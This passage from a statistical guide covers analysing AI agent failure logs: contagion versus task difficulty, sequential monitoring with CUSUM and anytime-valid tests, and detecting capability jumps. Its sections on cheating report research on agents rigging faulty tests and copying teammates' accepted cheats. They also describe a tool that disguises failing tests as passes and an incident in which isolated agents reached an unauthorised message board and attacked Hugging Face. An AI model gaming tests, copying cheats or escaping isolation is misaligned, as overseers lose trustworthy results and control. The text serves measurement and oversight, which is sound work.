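To tell these causes apart, an analyst needs the order of events for each person or agent. Early researchers on accident-proneness tried to do it from the number of accidents per person and failed. *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts* (2026) raises a similar problem with company defaults, where contagion between firms and shocks to the whole economy can produce similar yearly totals. Likewise, overdispersion in monthly totals from an incident database shows that incidents cluster but not why they do.

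### Tasks of unequal difficulty

Suppose an agent fails 5% of easy tasks and 45% of hard ones, and no outcome affects any other. It attempts 100 easy tasks and then 100 hard ones. The overall failure rate is 25%, and 45 of the 50 expected failures are on hard tasks. The share of failures followed by another failure is therefore about

0.9 × 45% + 0.1 × 5% = 41%

After a success, the next task fails only 20% of the time. This looks like strong contagion, and a permutation test on the whole log would give a p-value well below 1%. The log contains about 20 failures right after another failure, while random reorderings average about 12.

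If the team had run the 200 tasks in random order, a failure would have given almost no information about how hard the next task was, and the 41% would have dropped to about 25%.

For an existing log, the analyst can shuffle outcomes only within each difficulty group. In a group of n tasks with f failures, shuffling produces an average of f(f − 1)/n failures that immediately follow another failure. The average is 5 × 4/100, or 0.2, for the easy tasks and 45 × 44/100, or 19.8, for the hard ones. The total is 20, which matches the log, so the apparent contagion disappears once difficulty is accounted for.

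The groups have to come from outside the log, for example from earlier runs of the same tasks, and be fine enough that tasks within a group fail at similar rates. Suppose the hard group contains a block of tasks that fail 25% of the time followed by a block that fail 65% of the time. Then 54% of failures in that group are followed by another, compared with an overall failure rate of 45%, and some false contagion remains after the shuffle.

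A regression can do the same job:

log odds of failure = a(task) + b × (1 if the previous trial failed, otherwise 0)

Each task has its own intercept a, and b measures influence. *Approximate conditional inference for panel logit models* describes this as the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes. With few trials per task, estimating all the intercepts brings back streak selection bias, so the shuffle is safer.

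In *Simpson's Paradox and the Hot Hand in Basketball*, Wardrop (1995) looked at pairs of free throws by two Boston Celtics. Larry Bird made 88% of his second shots after making the first and 91% after missing it, and Rick Robey made 59% and 61%, so neither showed a hot hand. Combined, they made 81% after a hit and 73% after a miss, a significant difference (z = 1.99) that came entirely from pooling a strong shooter with a weak one.

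The same mistake can do great harm. A Dutch court convicted the nurse Lucia de Berk of murder after hearing that so many medical incidents were unlikely to fall in her shifts by chance. Another court cleared her in 2010. *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* (2010) points out that incident rates varied considerably among the three wards in the data, and that even modest differences in rates change the calculated odds by orders of magnitude.

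### Faults that hit many runs at once

Random order doesn't protect against an outage. If a server goes down for 20 runs, all 20 may fail together whichever tasks they contain.

Such faults are common enough to matter. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, as many as 6% of tasks on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark failed because of errors in the computing environment, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Lifting the limits on memory and processing cut these errors from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because heavy traffic slows the model's responses, though it hasn't measured this.

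A good check is to run known correct solutions through the same environment and grader at regular intervals. If these start to fail, the problem is in the environment or grader, not the agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends writing such a reference solution for every task. In a log, a task with a broken grader looks exactly like a very hard task, but the article warns that when a leading model never passes a task in many attempts, the task is usually broken.

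The team may want to exclude runs that an outage ruined. It should choose which runs to exclude from error logs rather than results, and report how many it dropped. Anthropic found that most tasks that crashed under the strictest limits would have failed anyway, so leaving out every crash would make the agent look better than it is.

The grader can also create dependence between scores. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studied how a language model's earlier answers influence its later answers to different questions. A model that grades successive runs in the same conversation may therefore give independent runs dependent scores. Grading each run in a new conversation prevents this, and regrading old runs in a different order shows whether it has already happened.

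### A rate that changes over time

If an agent's failure rate rises steadily from 5% to 45% over 200 runs, the overall rate is again 25%, and about 30% of failures are followed by another failure. This clustering is much weaker than the 41% from blocks of tasks, because the failure rate is well between those extremes for most of the runs.

To test for influence despite the drift, the analyst can shuffle outcomes only within short periods, such as 20 runs at a time. The rate moves only four points within each period, so drift barely affects the comparison. To test for the drift itself, the analyst compares failure rates across periods. This works only if the team randomised the task order. Otherwise, later tasks may just have been harder.

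Wardrop's free-throw data show that a success rate can change even when one outcome doesn't influence the next. Nine Celtics players made 72% of their first shots and 78% of their second, and eight of the nine did better on the second (z = 4.3 for all nine together). Yet no player's second shot depended significantly on whether the first had gone in. Wardrop suggests that the first shot served as practice. An agent's failure rate may similarly depend on its position in a session, so teams should record that position.

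Long-lasting influence is hard to tell from a shift. If one failed run corrupts a shared file that the next hundred runs read, the log will look as if the system got worse on that date. An experiment can separate the two by changing the earlier outcome on purpose and keeping everything else the same.

### Errors that feed on earlier errors

Several teams have done such experiments within single runs, treating each step as a trial. A language model reads its earlier steps before taking the next one, so its mistakes could plausibly lead to more.

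In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models look up the number assigned to a word each turn and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but when they had to answer directly, even the best model tested this way, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, any loss of accuracy must come from the length of the text. More errors in the history lowered accuracy further, an effect they call self-conditioning. The largest models stayed almost perfectly accurate with a long, correct history but still got worse when it contained errors. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every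 earlier answer was wrong.

Evidence from ordinary logs is much weaker. After reading annotated failures from ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, Sinha and colleagues estimated that 48% of them resembled self-conditioning. But an agent stuck on a task it can't do will also repeat its mistakes.

In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) compared observational and experimental evidence on whether failed actions make later failure more likely. On ALFWorld, the small model Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of runs without failed actions, but in only 6.7% of runs where failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text. To find out how much of this 33-point gap the errors caused, they paused runs partway through and inserted one to three failed actions that changed nothing in the simulated house. They inserted neutral text of the same length into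 other copies of the same runs. The errors lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than the neutral text did.

Most of the 33 points therefore probably came from hard tasks and from runs that were already going wrong. But three inserted errors are few compared with a history that is 40% errors. When the researchers instead deleted two real failed actions, success rose by 14 to 20 points, but the deletion also shortened the text, so the gain wasn't due only to removing errors.

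Newer models still seem to be influenced by their context, but less than older ones. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 11 reasoning models a wrong solution to a problem, told them to check it, and asked for a new one. On 60 hard competition problems, one wrong draft lowered the score of the small model GPT-OSS-20B by an average of 33 points. It lowered GPT-5's score by about three points and Gemini 3 Pro's by about two, drops small enough that chance could explain much of them. Telling the open models outright that the draft was wrong didn't remove the effect.

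These results seem to conflict with the finding that reasoning fixes self-conditioning, since Qwen3-32B fell from 65% to 41% on one set of problems, but the tasks differ. In the running-total task, the reasoning models didn't look back at their earlier answers, while Cheng and colleagues told models to examine a wrong answer to the problem they were solving. An agent that retries a failed task with its old attempts in view is probably more at risk than one that moves on to a new task.

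### Cheating that spreads between agents

Influence can also pass from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents got programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions told them not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

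OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That gap probably overstates the influence because of mixed difficulty. Teammates worked on the same problem, and some problems are easier to cheat on than others. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. The 4% is far lower, probably in part because records stayed free of cheating mainly on problems where cheating was difficult or less tempting.

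Vaid's other experiments avoid this by planting the record and comparing agents on the same problems. One accepted cheat still had a large effect:

| Model | Cheated with no cheat in the record | Cheated with one accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

Vaid also showed agents identical code and changed only its label. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the label said that an audit had reversed the code's acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. Both the label and simply seeing a method that works affect what agents do.

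A shared instruction can produce a cluster of cheating that looks like contagion, even among agents that have never seen one another's work. Of 68 lone agents told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated. Of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not told this, 4 cheated.

Fresh contexts stopped most of the spread of cheating to new tasks. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the conversation cheated, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the old agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference that chance could easily produce with 168 agents in each group.

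In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The spread of cheating depended heavily on the task, and on a second problem none of 3,055 agents cheated.

Contagion also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat in 84 attempts. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite order for slightly older models and a different set of tricks. After seeing ten examples of a file that makes failing tests look like passes, Claude Opus 4.7 used the trick in 85% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. A contagion rate measured for one model or one kind of cheat may not hold for another.

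### One weakness, many successful attacks

Attackers influence one another too, and this can make a system look as if it suddenly got worse. Say a red team makes 200 attempts a day and 1% succeed, or two a day. One tester then finds a prompt that works half the time and shares it. If half of the next day's attempts use it, the expected number of successes is

100 × 50% + 100 × 1% = 51

The success rate has jumped from 1% to about 25%, which is statistically significant on any test. But the system would have responded to the prompt in the same way a month earlier.

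To check, the team can try the shared prompt on a saved copy of the old system. If it also works half the time there, the weakness isn't new. The team should also record which method each success used. The 51 successes then count as one new method used about 50 times, plus one ordinary success. The number of methods better measures how many weaknesses the testers are finding, but the number of successes matters more for harm, because real attackers share prompts too.

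An incident in July 2026 involved both a shared fault and influence between agents. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but many started looking for ways to cheat, usually after receiving an impossible task by mistake, and found the others in the process. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, describes how a typical agent came across the board and joined the attack. It would therefore be badly wrong to treat the 700 as independent failures.

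### A design that separates the causes

A team that can plan its runs can separate these causes much more reliably than one that has only a log. Suppose a team wants to compare an old and a new version of an agent on 50 tasks, running each task four times per version, for 400 runs in total. It splits the runs into four rounds. In each round, it runs every task once on each version, in a new random order that mixes the versions.

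Every run starts with a fresh context, fresh files and an empty memory. Resetting the conversation alone isn't enough for agents that store notes between runs. In *When Errors Become Memories* (2026), restoring a corrupted memory did more to stop errors from spreading than correcting the conversation did, and doing both nearly eliminated them.

If clusters of failures appear in the new version's log, each part of the design helps to show why:

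| Cause of the clusters | With random task order | With fresh contexts, files and memory | Old version, run at the same times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal difficulty | Disappear | Remain | Often fails on the same tasks |
| Influence between runs | Remain | Disappear | Has no matching clusters |
| Outage or other shared fault | Remain | Remain | Fails at the same times |
| Change in the new version | Remain | Remain | Keeps its usual failure rate |

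Mixing the versions also keeps the comparison between them fair. Suppose both fail 10% of the time, but the team runs the old one in the first week and the new one in the second, when an outage ruins a tenth of the runs. The new version's failure rate will be 19%, and with 500 runs of each, the difference is highly significant (z = 4.1). If the team had mixed the versions throughout both weeks, both would have failed about 14.5% of the time.

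Repeating each task with different random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices) shows how often the agent fails that particular task. Bjarnason and colleagues needed 60,000 runs to measure this kind of variation well, but even four repeats allow a useful test. The analyst shuffles each task's four outcomes among the four rounds, which leaves differences in difficulty untouched. Tasks that always pass or always fail drop out of this comparison. (Because of the design effect, repeats add less information about the overall failure rate than new tasks would.)

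Fresh contexts prevent influence, so they can't show how strong it would be in real use, where agents often share memory, code and messages. To measure that, the team needs to assign runs randomly to either fresh contexts or a second group that shares these things. It can also plant an error, as Wang and colleagues did. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends planting it at a stage chosen beforehand, keeping clean runs for comparison and giving both groups the same budget.

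Agents that share a memory are not independent, so the team has to assign whole groups at random and compare the groups' average failure rates. Ten groups of 16 agents provide 160 outcomes but only ten independent results.

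## Monitoring a failure rate as results arrive

A team with an agent in daily use gets new results every hour and wants to detect problems quickly. The tests described so far are valid for one analysis, run after a number of trials fixed in advance. Rerunning them whenever new data arrive raises the false alarm rate far above the stated 5%, so continuous monitoring needs different methods.

### Why repeated checking misleads

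Suppose an agent's failure rate never changes, and a team plans to collect 1,000 trials but runs an ordinary 5% test after every 200. The chance that at least one of the five tests is significant is about 14%. Five tests on separate data would give 23%, but the chance is lower here because each test reuses the data from earlier ones. With ten equally spaced tests, it is about 19%. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated studies with 100 tests each and got false positives in 37.6% of them. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that a test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm on a stable model if someone keeps repeating it.

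Dashboards often retest a failure rate as each result arrives. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) examined a common check on AI judges that compares a judge's recent scores with human ratings and runs a 5% test after every new observation. In simulated streams of 1,200 items with no change, this check raised an alarm in 75% of streams on one dataset and 67% on another. When the streams did contain a change, 16 of 60 alarms on the first dataset came before the change. A test built for continuous checking raised false alarms in 3% of the same unchanged streams.

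### Planned looks in clinical trials

Medical researchers met this problem early, because they can't decently wait for the end of a trial if one treatment is clearly killing people. Their remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and use a stricter cutoff at each, so that the overall chance of a false alarm stays at 5%. Stuart Pocock proposed the same cutoff at every look in 1977. Two years later, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed cutoffs that start out extremely strict and relax towards the end. For five equally spaced looks, a result is significant if its p-value is below these levels:

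| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 4.1% |

Planning for several looks at the data requires a larger maximum sample than planning for one. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 15% takes 683 trials per version with a single look. With five looks and the same power, the maximum is about 840 per version under Pocock's plan and about 700 under O'Brien and Fleming's. Pocock's plan is more likely to stop early when the difference is large.

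Planned looks work well for an evaluation with a definite end, such as a two-week comparison before a release. They work poorly for a live service, because the team can't know in advance how many times it will look at the results over the next year.

### A test that allows unlimited checking

An anytime-valid test keeps its false-alarm guarantee however often the team checks and whenever it stops. One can be built from a running bet. Suppose an agent's normal failure rate is 2%, and the team wants to know if it has become 6%. The evidence starts at 1. After each trial, the team multiplies it by the probability of that outcome at a 6% failure rate divided by its probability at 2%:

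after a failure: 0.06 / 0.02 = 3

after a pass: 0.94 / 0.98 = 0.959

If the evidence ever reaches 20, the team rejects the 2% rate. Three failures at the very start are enough, since 3 × 3 × 3 is 27. Passes wear the evidence down slowly, and it takes about 26 of them to cancel one failure. The team can therefore replace the multiplication with a list of deadlines:

| Failure number | Raises an alarm if it comes by trial |
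|---|---|
| 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 37 |
| 5 | 64 |
| 6 | 92 |
| 8 | 147 |
| 10 | 201 |

If the failure rate really is 2%, the evidence has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, even if the team checks after every trial forever. At that rate, the expected multiplier is 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 0.959, which is 1, apart from rounding. The evidence therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. If more than one in 20 such gamblers reached $20 and stopped there, the average gambler would leave with more than $1, which fair bets don't allow. Mathematicians call this 5% limit Ville's inequality. It also holds for any failure rate below 2%, where the bets are unfavourable. The actual chance of a false alarm here is about 3.5%, because the evidence usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it.

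To see how long detection takes, it is easier to add logarithms than to multiply. At a true rate of 6%, each trial adds an average of

0.06 × 1.099 − 0.94 × 0.0417 = 0.0267

and the logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so the test needs about 112 trials on average. (Allowing for the jump past 20 raises this to about 125.) A one-off test of the same two rates needs 131 trials for 80% power and raises an alarm at six failures. After 131 trials, the running test has caught a 6% rate only about 65% of the time. That is what the team pays for being able to look whenever it likes, but it can also keep going, and a true 6% rate will eventually trigger an alarm.

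The test works best if the team guesses the new rate roughly right. By the same calculation, the test needs about 41 trials to raise an alarm if the true rate is 10%, and about 760 if it is 4%. If the true rate is below about 3.7%, the evidence shrinks on average, and the test will probably never raise an alarm. A team that doesn't know what rate to expect can run separate bets for new rates of 4%, 6% and 12% and average their evidence. The average also starts at 1 and is fair if the true rate is 2%, so the cutoff stays at 20.

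### Confidence sequences

A team often wants a range for the failure rate rather than a test of one value. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after every trial, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true rate.

To build one, Hsu and Shekhar run an anytime-valid test against every possible rate and keep the rates whose evidence is still below 20. For pass-or-fail trials there is a version simple enough for a spreadsheet. It bets on all possible failure rates equally, which makes every number of failures from 0 to n equally likely, with probability 1/(n + 1). The evidence against a candidate rate is 1/(n + 1) divided by the probability of the observed count at that rate. The analyst therefore keeps every rate at which

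probability of exactly this many failures > 1 / (20(n + 1))

For 9 failures in 50 trials, this gives a range of 5% to 39%, compared with 10% to 31% for Wilson's interval. For 90 failures in 500 trials, it gives 12.5% to 24.5%, compared with 14.9% to 21.6%. These ranges are between one and a half times and twice as wide as Wilson's, but the team may stop testing as soon as the range is narrow enough for its purpose.

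Monitoring many categories separately takes more trials than monitoring only the overall rate. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares one confidence sequence for an overall average with separate sequences for each group that are then combined. With J equal groups, the combined range is at least √J times as wide, and reaching a decision takes roughly J times as many trials. For ten categories of failure, the range is at least three times as wide. A team that needs only the overall rate should pool the trials and draw them in the same proportions as in actual use.

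### Deciding on an update with few labels

Stopping early saves the most work when a person must label each result. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) describes a procedure for deciding whether an update improved a model's accuracy, worsened it or left it within a stated tolerance. An AI judge first predicts the outcome for every prompt. People then label randomly drawn prompts one at a time, and each label corrects the judge's estimate and updates several running bets. The chance of a wrong decision is at most 5%, no matter when labelling stops.

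In simulations with 3,000 prompts and a tolerance of five percentage points, the procedure needed an average of 23 to 159 labels when the two versions gave different answers to 15% of the prompts, and 128 to 1,535 when they differed on all of them. Drawing prompts evenly without a judge took 2.45 times as many labels. In 28,800 replays on real question sets, neither this procedure nor the alternatives reached a wrong decision.

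A popular strategy uses most labels on prompts where the judge's confidence is low. In the hardest simulated case, the number of labels this strategy needed rose from 1,426 with a judge that was 93.3% accurate to 2,743 with one that was 99.9% accurate. The strategy rarely draws a prompt where the judge's confidence is high, so the label carries a huge weight when it does. One confident mistake could then lose the whole stake, so every bet has to stay small. Hsu and Shekhar also found that choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes beat more sophisticated rules.

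### Detecting a change that comes late

The running bet tests whether the failure rate has been too high since monitoring began, so it reacts slowly if a system works well for months and then deteriorates. After 1,000 trials with 20 failures, exactly the normal 2%, the evidence value has fallen below one hundred-millionth. If the failure rate then rises to 6%, it takes about 820 more trials for the evidence value to reach 20.

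The CUSUM rule (short for cumulative sum), which E.S. Page published in 1954, solves this by never letting the score fall below zero. It uses the same bets in logarithms:

after a failure: new score = old score + 1.099

after a pass: new score = old score − 0.0417, or 0 if that is negative

The team raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. At a 2% failure rate, the score falls by an average of 0.019 per trial and stays near zero. At 6%, it rises by an average of 0.0267 per trial. With a threshold of 6.9, an alarm requires at least seven failures, and seven are enough if they occur within 25 trials. The last time the score was at zero is a reasonable estimate of when the change began, which may be long before the alarm.

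CUSUM offers a different guarantee from the running bet. On a stable system it will raise a false alarm sooner or later, so the team controls how often this happens. According to *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022), no rule with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay. If the threshold is the logarithm of some number, the average time between false alarms is at least that number of trials. The logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, so this threshold gives at least 1,000 trials. The average delay in detecting a rise to 6% is roughly the threshold divided by the average gain per trial:

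6.9 / 0.0267 = about 260 trials

The guaranteed minimum is very cautious. For these two failure rates, the actual average between false alarms is roughly 80,000 trials, and the delay is closer to 235. With a threshold of 3, false alarms come about every 1,300 trials and the delay falls to about 90. A team should therefore simulate its own case before picking a threshold, because relying on the textbook bound can more than double the delay.

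Small changes take much longer to detect. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) uses CUSUM on right-or-wrong answers to catch companies whose hosted models get worse after passing an initial check. It finds that a drop half as large takes about four times as long to detect, the same ratio as for fixed sample sizes. Failure rates follow a similar pattern. With scores recalculated for a rise from 2% to 4% and the same threshold of 6.9, the delay is about 870 trials.

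### Undisclosed changes to a model

A team that uses another company's model may not know when the model changes. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Watching the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words reveals such changes sooner than counting failures does, because almost any modification will disturb those probabilities slightly.

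In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tracked 189 endpoints, each of which was one provider's interface to one model. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities for the first word of the reply. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of extra training. At GPT-4.1 prices, it costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint.

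The endpoints' monitoring periods add up to 42.8 years, or about 375,000 hourly comparisons. An ordinary 5% test at each comparison would have raised nearly 19,000 false alarms. The researchers instead compared each day's probabilities with the previous day's, and flagged a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Thirty-four of the changes affected models with published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable.

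Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 were real, or how many changes the rule missed. Two providers declined to give details and two didn't reply. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, a later study by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), looked only at the words that models returned, using prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first words. Over 23 days, it found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. One change was confirmed by a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

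These methods can detect a change, but it may be only a change in hardware, and they can't show whether the failure rate rose or fell. They are most useful for deciding when a team should run its own tests. They also provide an independent date for a before-and-after comparison.

### Declines within a conversation

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether monitors can detect a decline in accuracy while a single conversation is still in progress. Three small or older models tracked quantities such as budgets and warehouse stocks over 100 turns, with one question per turn. When they could see the full conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. It fell even when the questions did not get harder. Giving the models a correct summary of the current state instead raised their accuracy over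 the whole conversation by 52 to 59 percentage points.

The monitors caught little of this decline. In the conversations with full history, accuracy began falling at the first turn, before any detector could establish a normal range. Accuracy was also collapsing in the conversations meant to supply that range, so most versions of the accuracy monitor had no threshold that kept false alarms at 5%. Signals that can be computed without knowing the right answer were no better. In GPT-4o-mini, repeated answers to the same question became more alike as accuracy fell, because a model can repeat the same mistake consistently.

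Şenol also tested the monitors on the conversations with correct summaries, where the only declines came from questions that became harder on schedule. A CUSUM monitor caught 6 of 18 such declines in Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 in Gemma 3 12B within 33 turns. It missed so many partly because it averaged 20 turns at a time and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. A redesigned version caught 14 of 18 in Llama-3 70B, but also raised alarms in 3 of 12 conversations with no change.

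The main obstacle was the small amount of data in each conversation. With a normal accuracy of 80% and a window of 20 answers, a single test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy only if the drop is at least 24 points. Correcting for 67 looks at the data raises this to 38 points, while the scheduled changes lowered accuracy by 10 to 30. Pooling the same turn across six conversations lowers the detectable drop to 15 points, and pooling 18 lowers it to 9. When Şenol pooled six conversations, a CUSUM monitor caught all three kinds of scheduled change in both models. Its false-alarm rate is practically unknown, because there were only two unchanged pools per model. A company with thousands of conversations a day should therefore monitor across them rather than rely on a chart of any single one.

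### Dependence

The running bet requires each trial to have at most a 2% chance of failing, whatever happened in earlier trials, but the trials need not be fully independent. Tasks may differ in difficulty if the team draws them at random. Suppose instead that the order isn't random, and that a tenth of the tasks fail 20% of the time while the rest never fail, so the overall rate is 2%. If 20 hard tasks come first, they will produce about four failures, which multiply the evidence by 42 and set off a false alarm. A random task order prevents this, and it also helps separate the causes of clustering.

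In live use, nobody controls the order of the prompts. Xie (2026) notes in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that users adapt to earlier answers and that each prompt in a conversation depends on what came before. Planned looks and the CUSUM calculations above assume independent trials, so when failures cluster, false alarms are more frequent than the stated figures. The simplest fix is to count each conversation or user session as one trial. Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing prompts at random from a fixed pool. Their guarantee comes from the random draw, so it holds however the outcomes are related.

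### Contaminated baselines

All these methods compare new results with an estimated normal failure rate. If the 2% estimate comes from 5 failures in 250 trials, its 95% interval runs from 0.9% to 4.6%. If the true rate was 4% all along, the running bet will eventually raise an alarm even though nothing has changed. Building in some slack, for example by testing against 3% instead of 2%, gives some protection. Li similarly allows scores to fall 0.05 below their usual average, on a scale from 0 to 1, before the evidence starts to grow.

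A baseline can also be wrong because of when the team collected it. An unusually good month is a poor choice because, through regression to the mean, later months will probably look worse even if nothing has changed. If the decline has already begun when the baseline is collected, as in Şenol's conversations, failure looks normal. A baseline that moves with the data hides gradual drift. If the failure rate rises evenly from 2% to 6% over a year, each month is only a third of a percentage point worse than the one before, and comparing it with last month will almost never reveal the rise. A fixed baseline avoids this, but the team must replace it after a deliberate change of model. In an example from *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), a smaller model replaced a larger one, and the target was a miss rate of at most 10%. Setting the new model's cutoff from fresh data gave a miss rate of 9.9%,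 while reusing the old model's scores gave 16.4%.

Changing the AI judge can also distort the comparison, as it does between rounds of red-teaming. To detect this, Li has the current judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of 200 human-rated items alongside its normal work. The system being monitored can't affect those scores, so if they move, the judge has changed. Li tested the method by giving the judge stricter instructions, which lowered most of its scores. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in every run on the other. But the checks have to be frequent enough. In another test, with only 50 items and a check every 20 steps instead of every five, the method wrongly attributed 48 of 60 judge changes to the system.

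### What an alarm should trigger

The trials that set off an alarm exaggerate the failure rate, just as the worst of twenty weeks does. Three failures in the first ten trials give an observed rate of 30%, even if the true rate is 6%. The team should therefore check any alarm with a new set of trials, using a sample size and cutoff it wrote down before monitoring began.

To check whether a failure rate has risen from its normal 2% to a feared 6%, the team can run 200 new trials in random order and confirm the change if eight or more fail. That happens 4.9% of the time if the rate is still 2%, and 92% of the time if it has risen to 6%. The team runs this test once and doesn't count the trials that set off the alarm. If fewer than eight trials fail, the team resets the score to zero and resumes monitoring. A smaller rise is still possible, since a rate of 4% would produce fewer than eight failures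 almost half the time.

A team can use a more sensitive monitor if it confirms each alarm with a second test on new trials. With a CUSUM threshold of 3, false alarms occur about every 1,300 monitored trials, but the second test confirms only one in 20 of them, so a false confirmation occurs about every 27,000. If the failure rate really rises to 6%, the monitor takes about 90 trials to raise an alarm, and confirming it takes 200 more. Using a threshold of 6.9 without a second test would take nearly as long and would not give the team an unbiased estimate of the new rate.

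The team can act before those 200 trials are finished. Xie's list of responses includes human review, a fallback system and suspending a single feature, all of which are easy to reverse. If the failures could seriously hurt someone, the team should take one of these steps at the first alarm, but wait for the results of the fresh trials before making bigger decisions, such as withdrawing the model or announcing that it has become less safe.

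## Deciding whether a new model is a jump in capability

A team that monitors one agent can collect thousands of trials, but a chart of AI progress gains only one point with each new model, so a streak of fast progress may be just three models long. A new model that scores far above the last one may represent a jump, meaning a shift that the earlier trend didn't predict. The high score could also come from ordinary progress combined with luck, or from a change in the test.

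### Predicting the next score

The analyst fits a trend to the earlier models, uses it to predict an interval for the new model's score, and checks whether the actual score falls outside that interval. The fit has to exclude the new model, because including it would shift the trend towards its score.

Steady progress should look like a straight line on the chosen scale. A quantity that keeps doubling, such as a model's time horizon, therefore needs a logarithmic scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which a model should succeed half the time. For percentages, log odds usually work better. Going from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds of success by 1.5, while going from 90% to 95% multiplies them by 2.1, though it is half as many percentage points.

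Scores from different tests need a common scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) combines several maths benchmarks with a formula from educational testing:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.

Suppose six models came out four months apart and scored 130, 134, 135, 141, 142 and 146 on an index of this kind. The best straight line rises 3.1 points per release and predicts 149.0 for the seventh model. The scatter around the line, s, is 1.13 points. The 95% prediction interval is

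prediction ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx)

where n is the number of earlier models, x is the new model's date, x̄ is the average of the earlier dates, and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from that average. The value of t depends on n and is larger than the usual 1.96, because six models give only a rough estimate of the scatter. Here it is 2.78 and the square root is 1.37, so the interval is 149.0 ± 4.3, or 144.7 to 153.3.

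A score of 152 would therefore not be evidence of a jump, even though the gain over the last model is nearly twice the usual one. An analyst who treated the line as exact and used 1.96 × 1.13 would get an interval of 146.8 to 151.2 and wrongly report a jump. With the same scatter but only three earlier models, the correct interval is ±26 points, which is too wide to be useful. It narrows to ±7.7 with four models and ±3.0 with twelve.

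The new score may also be much less certain than the old ones. In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra, who now works at METR, expected it to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of falling between 15 and 40 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within two months, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

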